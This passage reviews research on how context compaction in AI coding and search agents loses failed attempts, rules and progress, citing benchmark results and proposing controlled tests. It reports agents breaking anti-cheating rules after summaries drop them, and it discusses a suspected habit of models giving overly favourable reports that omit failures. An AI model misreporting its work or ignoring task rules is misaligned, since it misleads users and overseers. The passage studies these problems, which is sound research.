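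Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are "compaction-friendly" because the goal stays fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent can read its own files to find out where it was. This fits the explanation well, but they did not test it directly by comparing tasks that differed only in whether the work stayed on disk. They do cite a result from a very different kind of task. A GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark, where it needed only a few facts from its input, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line.

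Next, they compared five ways of compacting at the threshold of 160,000 tokens. The baseline was self-summarization, in which the agent's own model writes the summary. One alternative also cleared old tool outputs, and another saved a copy of the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. A third removed the model's older reasoning before it wrote the summary. The last used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the summary. The table gives the PaperBench scores (maximum 1).

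| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarization | 0.59 | 0.38 | Baseline |
| Clearing old tool outputs | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Saving the full history to a file | Close to baseline | About 0.24 | Close to baseline |
| Removing older reasoning | 0.43 | No drop | No drop |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 | Within the baseline's margin of error |

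No method clearly beat self-summarization on any of the three benchmarks, and on ProgramBench the choice of method made no significant difference. The result for GPT-5.4 without its older reasoning is suggestive, because an agent would explain in its reasoning why it abandoned an idea. But the reasoning also contains plans and interpretations of results, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these the agent missed.

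In principle, the saved history let agents recover every failed attempt, yet scores did not improve. Perhaps the agents had lost nothing that mattered for these tasks, or they may seldom have had reason to look, since an agent won't search for a failure it doesn't know about.

Successes are easier to recover than failures, but the record of them can also be lost. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had just fixed a bug when a version of their method that ranked messages by score alone dropped the record of the fix. It kept an older analysis that described the faulty code as current. When the agent opened the file again, it found the fix in place but had no record of writing it. The agent concluded that the problem had "already been fixed", and repeated this until the session ended.

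### Losses that add up

An item missing from one summary will usually be missing from the next, so a small difference in how often successes and failures are kept can grow over repeated compactions. If each compaction keeps an item with probability r, independently of the others, the item survives k compactions with probability rᵏ. For example, if each compaction keeps 95% of the successes and 85% of the failures, about 60% of the successes but only 20% of the failures remain after ten compactions. In practice the gap could be larger, because the agent can recover a lost success from its files.

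These percentages are invented, but Salle and colleagues measured how often summaries lose rules. The ProgramBench task contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. In OpenCode the summary replaced the whole history, including the task description, so a rule survived only if the summary restated it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary still contained. A person checked 110 of the summaries without seeing the model's judgments and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as kept, so the true losses may be slightly higher than measured.

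On average, the first summary of a run was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. The models differed widely.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

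Claude Opus 4.6 compacted far less often than the GPT models, so the averages for later summaries probably come mostly from models that lose more rules at every compaction. This may explain part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65. Salle and colleagues warn that few runs lasted beyond the 28th compaction, which makes the last figure less reliable.

Later compactions also removed a smaller share of the rules, on average, than the first, which removed about 31%. If each later one had removed 31% of what was left, fewer than 3% of the rules would have remained in the tenth summary, but about 36% did. The mix of models could explain this, if some keep most rules indefinitely and others lose them at once. Or a summarizer may copy an item from an earlier summary more readily than it finds the same item in a long history. If that holds for failures, the first compaction after a failed attempt matters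 most to whether later summaries include it.

The length of the history may contribute. When Wang and colleagues shortened tool-using agents' histories to 10,000 tokens, the summaries kept up to about 90% of the rules, far more than at 100,000. But an agent that compacts early also compacts more often. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their results don't show whether compacting early preserves more rules over a full run.

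Repeated summarization seems to lose other information too. Salle and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zahn and Chana, who found the same compounding effect on a test of retained facts. But compounding only enlarges an existing difference between successes and failures, so something else must cause that difference.

### A habit of favourable reports

Models may also have learned to leave out failures when reporting on their work. Developers train them partly on ratings of their answers, and people may prefer a confident account of finished work to a list of things that went wrong. In Anthropic's illustration of a Claude Code session, the agent ends a task with "Fixed token rotation. Added regression test. All tests pass." This is a sensible message for a user, but a compaction summary in the same style would leave out whatever the agent had tried before the fix.

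With such a habit, summaries would omit failures even when the instruction named them or the next step depended on them. They would also make failures sound milder, for example by describing a broken change as partial progress. Subbiah and colleagues found overly positive summaries of life interviews, but this is at best a distant parallel. Neither Salle and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested for anything like this pattern.

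Salle and colleagues offer the related conjecture that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it, in which case the violation would cause the omission. The timing allows for this with Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a ProgramBench rule in 12 runs and did so before the first compaction in 10 of them. The GPT models' first violation came after at least one compaction in 20 of 21 such runs, and in 15 of them the latest summary no longer contained the rule in question. But these models lost most rules at almost every compaction, so we would expect the rule to be missing before a violation anyway.

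The researchers then looked only at runs that had followed the rules up to the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the cases where the latest summary had lost it, and in 0.3% of the cases where the summary had kept it. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could easily be due to chance. In these data, summaries lost rules much more often than agents broke them.

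### How far rules resemble failed attempts

Many rules and failed attempts exist only in the history, and an agent can make progress without them. A summary might therefore treat an old dead end much as it treats an instruction not to touch a file.

Failed attempts may be less likely than constraints to survive summarization. The summarization instructions for Codex and OpenCode mention constraints but not errors. Developers can also protect rules in the task description by keeping it word for word, as Inspect does and as Lindenbauer and colleagues did when they compared summaries with observation masking. This doesn't protect failed attempts, because they happen after the task description is written.

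Other differences favour failed attempts. A rule is often a single sentence, and Wang and colleagues placed theirs in histories on unrelated subjects. A failed attempt can take up dozens of steps, including error messages and the agent's comments on them, and it is part of the task that the summary describes. It may also be recent, and most of the summarizers Wang and colleagues tested kept a rule more often when it appeared near the end of the history. However, this did not hold for histories from tool-using agents, which are the closest to the case here. Finally, an agent that forgets a failure can rediscover it by repeating it, which takes some time, but it may learn about a forgotten rule only when the user complains.

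The studies of rules therefore make it plausible that summaries lose failed attempts, but they can't show how often this happens. The comparison is closest for an attempt that the agent mentioned briefly and never returned to, and weakest for a failure that the agent is still working on, which the summarizer has good reason to include because the next step depends on it.

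## How often are failed attempts lost in practice?

No published study seems to measure directly how often summaries lose failed attempts. The closest is CompAct-Bench, in which Chen and colleagues checked summaries of agents' histories against lists of the information the agents needed and found that about a quarter of it was missing. The results don't separate failures from successes, and the error category closest to a lost failure was rare.

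### How CompAct-Bench works

Of the benchmark's 200 tasks, 79 involve answering a difficult question by searching the web, 96 involve fixing a real software bug, and 25 are office tasks from an internal collection. An agent attempted every candidate task three times, and Chen and colleagues kept only those it solved each time, so that a later failure would not simply mean the task was too hard. They also excluded runs of fewer than eight rounds.

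For each task, they took one successful run and cut it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. Twelve models each summarized everything before the cut to about a tenth of its length. The software requested revisions until a summary was within 3% of the target length, up to a limit of 30 calls, so that a model couldn't do better just by writing more. The instruction was to include "key facts, decisions, tool call results" and whatever else the agent needed to continue. It did not mention failed attempts, though a summarizer could treat a rejected option as a decision.

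An agent then continued from the summary, with the files as they were at the cut. Claude Opus 4.8 continued all the search and coding tasks and GPT-5.5 Codex continued the office tasks, regardless of which model had written the summary. The agent could take as many actions as the original run had needed from that point, so if the original run took 40 actions and the cut came after 10, the agent could take 30. Each summary had three separate continuations.

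### Success after compaction

On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. It completed the most (68.5%) with summaries by Claude Opus 5 and the fewest (46.0%) with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro.

The agent had previously solved every task three times out of three, so compaction appears to have made it fail about four tasks in ten, though the limit on actions may explain part of this. In each of the three kinds of task, more than 90% of the failures happened because the agent ran out of actions, and a new attempt can take longer than the original even if no information is missing. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the agent succeeds under the same limit with its full history, so we can't tell how many of these failures the summaries caused.

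They did test the agent with neither the history nor a summary. In coding tasks it still had the files from the original run.

| Task and what the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, task description only | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, task description and files | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, with a summary as well | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

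When agents continued from a summary, later cuts led to worse results on search tasks and better results on coding tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because coding edits remain in files, while everything an agent has learned in a search can only be passed on through the summary. The agent succeeded in 86.9% of cases when the original run had edited at least one file before the cut, and in 53.0% when it hadn't.

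This supports the view that successful work can survive in files even if the summary omits it. But a late cut can also leave little to do, and 41% of the successful continuations after the latest coding cut finished within two actions. The summary still added about 14 percentage points at the two later cuts, so it must have contained something useful that the agent couldn't easily get from the files. That could include failed attempts, but the scores don't show what it was.

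### What the summaries omitted

To find out what was missing, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol annotate the runs in three stages. It first read the task and the history before the cut, without seeing any summary, and listed the separate pieces of information needed to continue. The lists averaged 27.9 items and ranged from 17 to 44. About 38% of the items were facts, 24% described progress and 21% were goals or constraints. The remaining 17% recorded the status of an idea, such as whether the agent had confirmed it, rejected it or left it open.

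The model then compared each summary with the list, without being shown how the continuation had gone. It classified 69.1% of the items as preserved, 25.3% as omitted and 5.6% as distorted, or about seven omitted and one or two distorted items per summary. Information that the agent might have recovered from files did not count as preserved.

When a loss or distortion made the summary a worse basis for continuing, the model also gave it one or more of six labels. Finally, the model read the continuation without seeing the summary or the labels and noted what the agent did, such as whether it repeated finished work.

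The table shows how often each label occurred in failed continuations. In an early failure, the agent stopped before using all its actions, typically because it submitted a wrong answer. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between failed continuations with the error and those without it. For example, +18.2 means that the agent repeated finished work in a larger share of those with the error.

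| Error | Meaning | Early failures with it | Failures from running out of actions with it | Difference in repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact or piece of evidence is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% | +18.2 |
| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% | +7.4 |
| Premature commitment | An open hypothesis appears as a conclusion | 56.7% | 46.0% | −2.0 |
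| Lost resolution | A question that the agent had resolved or rejected is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% | +14.2 |
| Progress or state loss | The summary misreports what the agent has done or still has to do | 55.2% | 44.6% | +13.8 |
| Constraint or goal distortion | A goal or restriction is changed or missing | 25.4% | 24.3% | +1.5 |

In one coding task, leaving a key finding out of the summary led agents to repeat work. The original agent had found the cause of a bug and an existing function that would help fix it, but had not yet changed any file. Four of the twelve summaries did not name the function. The agents that continued from those four had eight actions left, used about half of them to find the function again, and failed to fix the bug. The other eight summaries named the function, and four of the agents that continued from them fixed the bug.

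Premature commitment could be just as damaging when an attempt has failed or is about to fail. In one search task, an agent looking for a school with a Latin name found Emmanuel College, whose name is Hebrew. It moved on and eventually found the right school. But one summary presented Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that continued from that summary submitted the wrong answer after two actions.

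These annotations have several weaknesses. GPT-5.6-Sol was also one of the twelve summarizers, so its own summaries may be more likely than other models' to include what it judges important. Chen and colleagues reviewed some of the annotations by hand and found them consistent with the definitions, but they give no rate of agreement. They report labels only for failed continuations. At least 85% of these had one of the six errors, but successful continuations might have had them nearly as often. The differences in behaviour are also only associations, and an unusually difficult history could cause both a poor summary and repeated work.

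### Why a lost resolution is so rare

Lost resolution is the closest of the six labels to a lost failure. In the invented export test example, this label would apply if the summary left out the agent's decision to drop the theory that the database server was down, or if it listed that theory as still to be checked.

The lost resolution label appeared in none of the early failures and in 3.6% of the failures where the agent ran out of actions. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of cases, but their percentages are consistent with 67 early failures and roughly 970 of the others, about 35 of which would have the label. At the same rate, we would expect only two or three cases among the early failures, so finding none is not surprising.

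The link to repeated work is also weak because there are so few cases. Even if we treat the cases as independent, the 14.2-point difference is uncertain by about 16 points in either direction. The 18.2-point difference for critical omission is much more reliable because it is based on about 500 cases. When a summary had lost a resolution, the agent was 3.0 points less likely to reopen a question it had already answered. This is the opposite of what we would expect and is probably noise.

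The rarity of this label counts against the strongest version of the claim that summaries drop failures. *Compaction Traps* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, says a summary may mention an error but "reliably loses the causal chain" behind it, including which approaches the error rules out. If summaries regularly hurt agents by leading them back to options they had already rejected, the annotator should have found more than about 35 cases in a thousand failures.

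The 3.6% figure is the share of certain failed continuations whose summary lost at least one rejected option that still mattered. To calculate how often summaries lose such options, we would need to know how many of the histories contained one. If only one in ten did, summaries lost it in over a third of those cases, whereas the loss rate was very low if every history contained several.

The lists don't answer this question. They have four or five items per task about the status of ideas, but these include confirmed and open ideas as well as rejected ones, and Chen and colleagues report the 25.3% omission rate only for all items together. Their annotations probably contain enough information to calculate separate rates, which may be the easiest way to get a first answer.

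Many failed attempts would also fall under other labels. A summary that omits a reverted change might be labeled as progress loss, because the change is part of the agent's progress, or as critical omission if the error message was important, or it might receive no label. The summaries omitted about seven items each, yet around half of the failed continuations had no critical omission, so the annotator must have considered many omitted items harmless or classed them as something else.

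The choice of tasks probably lowers the count too. All the original runs succeeded, on tasks the agent could solve every time, and such runs are likely to have fewer dead ends than runs on harder tasks. The coding histories were especially short. The full runs averaged 8,800 tokens, and the part before the cut averaged between 2,300 and 5,500, far less than would normally trigger compaction. At the earliest cut, only 30% of the coding runs had edited a file, so the other 70% can't have contained a reverted change for a summary to lose.

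Agents reopened an already resolved question in 30.1% of the failed continuations where this was possible, which is hard to reconcile with the low count. Agents may often reconsider a rejected option even when the summary records the rejection, or the annotator may have missed some lost resolutions.

### A rejected article that eight summaries reopened

The benchmark includes a case study of reopening in which the task was to name the author responsible for an article about a clinical trial. According to the question, the article had seven authors, and the trial excluded 63 of the people interested in it.

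After ten rounds of searching, the agent had found an article about exercise for people with cancer that matched the number 63. It then noticed that the article had eight authors and decided to "look for a different article with exactly 7 authors". In the original run, it kept searching for another 39 actions and found the right article, which was about meditation and yoga for irritable bowel syndrome.

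Chen and colleagues cut this run shortly after the agent rejected the first article. All twelve summaries mentioned that the article had eight authors instead of seven, but their conclusions differed. Qwen 3.7 Plus wrote that the agent had set the article aside. Kimi K3 listed the mismatch as an unresolved issue and suggested "one author excluded from count" as a possible explanation.

| How the summary presented the article | Summaries | Successful continuations | Actions the agent used |
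|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, look for another | 3 | 3 | 4, 28 and 36 |
| Mismatch noted, no next step given | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Possibly still correct | 8 | 3 | 22 to 36 if successful, otherwise all 39 |

The agents that ran out of actions had spent many of them rechecking the rejected article or searching for related trials. One of these agents searched for the right person in its last action, so it could not confirm the answer.

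All four agents whose summary did not reopen the article succeeded, but only three of the other eight did. With twelve summaries, a split this favourable would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Two of the agents that knew about the rejection still needed 28 and 36 actions, so a correct summary did not guarantee a quick search. Chen and colleagues chose their case studies to illustrate a mechanism clearly, so this case study doesn't show how common the problem is.

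It does show that counting facts can miss a lost failure. All twelve summaries mentioned the attempt and why it failed, so a checker that looked for "eight authors, not seven" would have given them all full marks. But eight of the twelve left out the outcome, which was that the agent had decided against this article.

In another case study, an agent looking for the name of a yacht kept finding "Peregrine" on spam pages, which it distrusted. All twelve summaries kept this name with a warning that it was unverified, and no agent submitted it. However, nine summaries dropped the correct name, "Seeker 1", which had appeared only in results that the agent took for spam. The other three mentioned it but treated it as spam. A summarizer that trusts the agent's judgement about what is worthless can therefore omit information that the agent was wrong to dismiss.

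### Other evidence on lost failures

Outside CompAct-Bench, some researchers check summaries for failures but combine the result with other qualities. In *CompactionRL* (2026), for example, a model judge is instructed to check whether a summary accurately preserves requirements, the current state, failures, obstacles and next steps. The judge scores the summary's faithfulness and usefulness from 0 to 5, so a summary that lost only a failure could get the same score as one that lost only a success.

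Another approach is to work backwards from an agent's mistake. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out something written in the summary. Of these summary entries, 22 had no support in any earlier output, and another 3 contradicted an earlier output. Claims added by the summarizer therefore led to many of these failures. Omissions may have led to at least as many, but this method is less likely to detect them, because an agent that repeats a forgotten mistake isn't following any entry in the summary.

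Counting repeated actions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) analysed 590 compactions at which an agent had continued three to five times from the summary and three to five times from the text it replaced. At 344 of them, the agent's next three actions included more calls that failed or repeated an earlier call when it worked from the summary than when it worked from the original text. Some of these differences will be noise, because there were so few continuations. More importantly, the count combines repeated failures with repeated successes. In the paper's example, four of the five agents that continued from the summary repeated a request for payment records that had worked the first time.

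### A test that compares failures with successes

A direct test would use complete histories from real runs, including failed runs. Two people would list the main steps in each history and mark each one as successful or failed before seeing any summary. A step should be an attempt with a clear result, such as a code change and the tests that followed it. A model would then summarize each history, and the two people would check which steps the summary kept.

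Suppose, with invented numbers, that the histories contain 60 successful steps and 40 failed ones. The summaries keep 54 of the successful steps (90%) and 26 of the failed ones (65%). The gap is

0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

If each step counts as independent, the standard error of this gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 60 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.085,

and the 95% interval is 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.085, or about 8 to 42 points. The data would then be good evidence that summaries lose more failures than successes, but they would leave the size of the difference very uncertain. With four times as many steps and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 17 to 33 points.

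However, a summary often doesn't keep or drop steps independently. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a test with a block of ten facts in a coding agent's history. Every summary kept either all ten or none. This is an extreme case because the facts were next to each other, but a summarizer might also keep or drop a whole phase of work at once.

Suppose the 100 invented steps come from 20 histories, each with three successful steps and two failed ones. In the extreme case, each summary keeps either all or none of the steps of each kind, with 18 summaries keeping all three successes and 13 keeping both failures. The retention rates are still 90% and 65%, but only 20 independent observations of each kind remain. If summaries lose successes and failures independently, the interval for the difference widens to about 0 to 50 points. An analysis should therefore treat each history as one unit.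 A test with many short lists of steps is also better than one with a few long lists.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as keeping a failure. *ACON* (2025), which presents a method for shortening agents' histories, describes an agent that repeatedly tried to use a file system without logging in properly. The shortened history left out these attempts but kept the lesson that the agent needed a username, a password and the access token it received after logging in. The agent then completed the task. A strict check would count the failed attempts as lost, even though the history kept what the agent needed to learn from them.

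Checking separately for the attempt, its outcome, the reason and any lasting effects would be better. The clinical trial case would then show that the outcome was lost, and the login case that the attempts were lost but the reason was preserved. Successful steps need the same checks, because a test that requires a reason for every failure but only a mention of every success would make failures seem to be lost more often, even if summaries treated both alike.

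### Age, length and later relevance

Even a large, precisely measured gap might not mean that summarizers leave out steps because they failed, since failed steps also differ from successful ones in other ways that could affect what a summary keeps.

An agent often tries several things that fail before finding one that works, so its failures tend to be older than its successes. In the export test, for example, attempts A and B came before the fix to the leaking connection. A summarizer that favours recent steps will therefore lose more failures than successes, even if its choices don't depend on whether a step worked.

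The length of a failed step could make a summary more or less likely to include it. A failed test can produce pages of error messages, which might make the step more noticeable. But an agent may also abandon an idea after a single command, which a summarizer could easily overlook. To control for both age and length, researchers could compare each failed step with a successful step of about the same age and length from the same history.

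Later relevance is perhaps the most important of these differences. A summarizer should drop steps that no longer matter, and a larger share of failures than of successes may be such steps. The following invented numbers have the same totals as before, 54 of 60 successes and 26 of 40 failures.

| Step | Successes kept | Failures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Still relevant to the task | 48 of 48 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
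| No longer relevant | 6 of 12 (50%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |
| All steps | 54 of 60 (90%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |

Here the summarizer keeps every relevant step and half of the others, whether they succeeded or failed. The 25-point gap arises only because 80% of the successes are still relevant, compared with 30% of the failures. If real data looked like this, there would be little reason to worry about the lost failures.

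Relevance is harder to judge for a failure than for a success. If an agent writes a function and uses it later, the history shows that the function mattered. If an agent remembers that an approach failed, it doesn't try it again, and the history looks the same as if the agent had no reason to retry the approach anyway. A rater who looks only for later uses of each step will call too many failures irrelevant.

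Researchers could test whether a missing failure is relevant by running the agent several times from the same summary, with and without a sentence about the failure, and checking whether it repeats the failed attempt more often without the sentence. This requires many extra runs for each step, so it would probably be feasible only for a sample of the steps.

Researchers could also insert steps into existing histories, as Wang and colleagues did with users' rules. They would write two versions of a short episode in which the agent tries a command-line option, one where it works and one where it doesn't, and put each version at the same point in the same history. The two episodes would then be equally old and nearly the same length. This comparison would be better controlled but less realistic, since real failures are part of the surrounding work and the agent often returns to them. It would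 make sense to run both kinds of test and check whether the results agree.

Finally, the result will depend on the instruction to the summarizer. Some published designs instruct it to remove failed attempts and errors. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a personal agent system, describes summaries that keep completed work and open decisions but discard "the exploratory process". *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) includes an instruction to "filter or correct" incorrect or irrelevant intermediate states. With such wording, a gap would mostly reflect what the developers asked for. A fair test would use at least one neutral instruction and one explicit request to include failed attempts. If the gap disappeared with the second, the problem would be easy to fix, and if it remained, the model would be a more likely cause.

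## What goes wrong when an agent no longer knows what failed?

Losing the record of a failed attempt does no harm if the agent never needs it again. Otherwise, the agent may waste a few actions, run longer, or give a wrong answer, or a mistake may stay in the user's files because nobody knows about it.

### Repeating a failed attempt

The simplest consequence is that the agent repeats the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues found more repeated work in failed continuations when the summary lacked something important, but their figure includes repeats of successful work as well as of failed attempts.

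*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested repetition more directly with Battleship, a game in which a player fires at grid cells to find hidden ships. Firing at the same cell twice achieves nothing. Without a record of their own shots, the most capable models repeated an earlier shot 77% to 91% of the time. They never declined to fire, and Claude Opus's hits fell from 6.75 to 0.375.

The models lost the record of every shot, which is more than a typical compaction removes. A high rate of repetition is still plausible for agents in general, because a model given the same information tends to make the same choice.

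Repeating a failed attempt does more harm in some cases than in others. In the export test example, raising the time limit again would waste little time, but installing the new connection pool again would break the same eleven tests, and the agent might leave another stray change in the settings when it undoes the work.

*Slipstream* (2026), which presents a method for validating summaries, found that most visible deviations caused by compaction errors began within the first few steps after compaction. However, an agent may return to a forgotten dead end only after hours of other work, when the repetition is hard to trace to the summary. Counts of visible deviations may therefore miss some late ones.

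### Longer runs with summaries

Agents can also use their failures to decide when to stop. After ten attempts without progress, submitting the work as it is or asking the user for help may be better than trying again. An agent whose summary omits most of those attempts may keep trying.

Lindenbauer and colleagues suggested this explanation after they found that summaries made some agents' runs longer. They tested SWE-agent with five model configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with a limit of 250 turns per task. Two of the configurations used the same models as others but with "thinking", which means reasoning at greater length before acting. The researchers ran each configuration separately with its full history, with observation masking and with summaries. The table shows the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

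| Model | Full history | Observation masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

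Both methods cut costs by 42% to 57% in four of the five configurations. The exception was Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose median run lasted 15 turns. The software wrote its first summary after 31 turns, so most of these runs were never summarized.

Solve rates mostly stayed about the same when the history was shortened. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking solved significantly fewer issues with either masking or summaries than with its full history, and its solve rate was five percentage points lower with summaries than with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues' general conclusion that shortening the history doesn't significantly reduce solve rates therefore doesn't hold for every model they tested.

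Masking was the cheapest option in four configurations. It cost less than summaries partly because writing the summaries took up to 7.2% of the total cost of an issue. Run length also contributed. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with its full history. Qwen3-Coder's runs with summaries were 15% longer than those with the full history and 13% longer than those with masking. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, however, summaries were the cheapest method, and masking made runs 13% longer than the full history did.

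The additional turns did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Flash's solve rate was 0.4 points higher with summaries than with masking, and Qwen3-Coder's was one point lower.

Masking alone was not always the best option in two smaller experiments on 50 issues. In OpenHands, another coding agent, masking did much worse than summarizing when it kept only the ten latest observations, but did as well after the researchers retuned that number. In SWE-agent, they combined the two methods, masking old observations first and summarizing only after many more turns. The combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

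All these models date from 2025. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* allows a rough check with two models from 2026, on tasks involving simulated apps (AppWorld) or office documents, spreadsheets and email (OfficeBench). The table shows the average number of steps per task. In the third method, the software deleted the oldest turns without summarizing them.

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Summaries | Oldest turns deleted |
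|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 12.1 | 18.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 22.0 | 23.6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 11.2 | 13.7 | 23.2 |
| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 13.4 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

Runs with summaries were longer than runs with the full history in three of the four cases. The researchers triggered compaction at only 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench, so the agents lost information far more often than most deployed agents would.

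### Do summaries hide signs of failure?

Lindenbauer and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their data only partly support it. If runs grew longer because summaries hid failures, an agent with its full history should stop much sooner. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped only two turns sooner. Most of the gap between 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking arose because masking shortened the runs, even though masking also hides error messages. Perhaps the agent's own comments on its failures, which masking keeps, were enough to show it what had failed. The Qwen3-Coder results fit the explanation better, because its runs were about equally long with masking and with the full history, and only summaries lengthened them.

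SWE-agent automatically deletes retries after syntax errors, so even the "full" histories left out some failures, and none of the three methods showed the agent everything that had gone wrong.

A simpler explanation is that agents spend the extra turns finding lost information again. In the 2026 results, runs were longest when the software deleted old turns without writing a summary, so no summary could have made those agents' progress look better than it was. Some of the extra steps may come from unsolved tasks that ran until the 50-step limit. In either case, losing information can lengthen a run even if the agent's sense of when to stop is unaffected.

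The wording of the summarizer's instruction may also matter. Lindenbauer and colleagues instructed their summarizer to list completed and pending work separately. In the example they gave it, the bug is fixed and all tests pass, but the pending tasks are to create a pull request (a proposal to merge the change) and update the documentation. A summarizer that follows this example could give the agent more work than the user requested. The instruction also covers failing tests and error messages, but it has no field for abandoned approaches.

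Summaries can also lengthen a run by letting an agent continue past the point where its full history would have filled its context window and forced it to stop. This could have affected the Qwen models, whose windows held 122,000 or 256,000 tokens, but is unlikely to explain the results for Gemini, whose window holds a million.

One experiment seems to count against the idea that summaries lengthen runs by hiding signs of failure. Using GPT-4.1 mini on 150 issues, the researchers asked the summarizer to assess whether the agent was stuck or repeating itself. Making failure clearer should have shortened the runs, but the runs became even longer and cost more, and the agent solved no more issues. However, the instruction also asked what the agent had not yet tried, which encourages further attempts. A list of failed attempts without advice would have been a better test.

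Summaries do seem to lengthen runs for some models, then, but hidden failures are only one of several possible reasons.

### Acting on false certainty

When a summary omits a failure or a doubt, the remaining information can look more certain than it is. *Slipstream* describes a real run in which an agent was considering three people as possible answers to a question, one partially verified and two unverified. The summary dropped the correct person. The agent had no way to tell that its list was incomplete, and it eventually gave a wrong answer.

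Summaries can also add false certainty. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* examined this with GPT-5.6 Luna, which attempted 90 AppWorld tasks three times each. The model wrote its own summaries, following an instruction from OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

The agent failed in 44 runs, but the researchers excluded nine because the task contained an error. The remaining 35 are the failed runs described earlier. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in the summary. Only four of those entries had support in an earlier output.

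In 15 of the 29 runs, the entry had changed the meaning of the user's instructions. For example, one user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including some the friend had not asked for. In five runs, the summary included an invented item for the agent to deliver, such as a transaction number that the task did not require.

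Most of these errors have little to do with forgotten failures. The closest cases are among six runs in which the entry either repeated an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete. The study is still relevant because it shows that an agent can tell little about where an entry came from. A test result and the summarizer's guess can appear in the same list, and the agent no longer has the history it would need to tell them apart.

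It's less clear that entries without support are especially dangerous. Agents act on plans, and most plans in these summaries had no support anyway. An automatic judge found no support for 67.7% of the open tasks and 86.1% of the pending user requests. Language models that checked a sample of decisions and open tasks judged 90.6% of the unsupported entries and 92.2% of the supported ones to be correct, so unsupported entries were only slightly more likely to be judged wrong. The 35 failures also came from only ten task templates, with nine from a single template.

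### Removing unsupported entries

The researchers' remedy is to delete unsupported entries before the agent sees the summary. Their software splits the summary into entries and, for each one, searches the earlier outputs for passages with similar wording. It then gives the entries and passages to Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev estimates whether each entry contains information from an earlier output or from the previous summary. The software deletes entries with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The next compaction builds on the shortened summary.

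The agent still has the user's request word for word, so the request does not count as a source. If the software deletes a misleading restatement of the request, the agent can go back to the original.

The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Summaries | Summaries without unsupported entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
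| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The remedy improved this measure in all four cases, although the smallest gain was two tasks out of 95. The average success rate per run changed less, rising by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three cases and falling by one point in the fourth. Jev cost less than $0.002 per task. When the agent's own model judged instead, results were worse than with no deletions in three of the four cases.

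The improvement may not come entirely from removing false certainty. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the agent failed ten tasks at least twice with ordinary summaries but always solved them after the deletions. The researchers could trace the failures to an unsupported entry for only four of these tasks.

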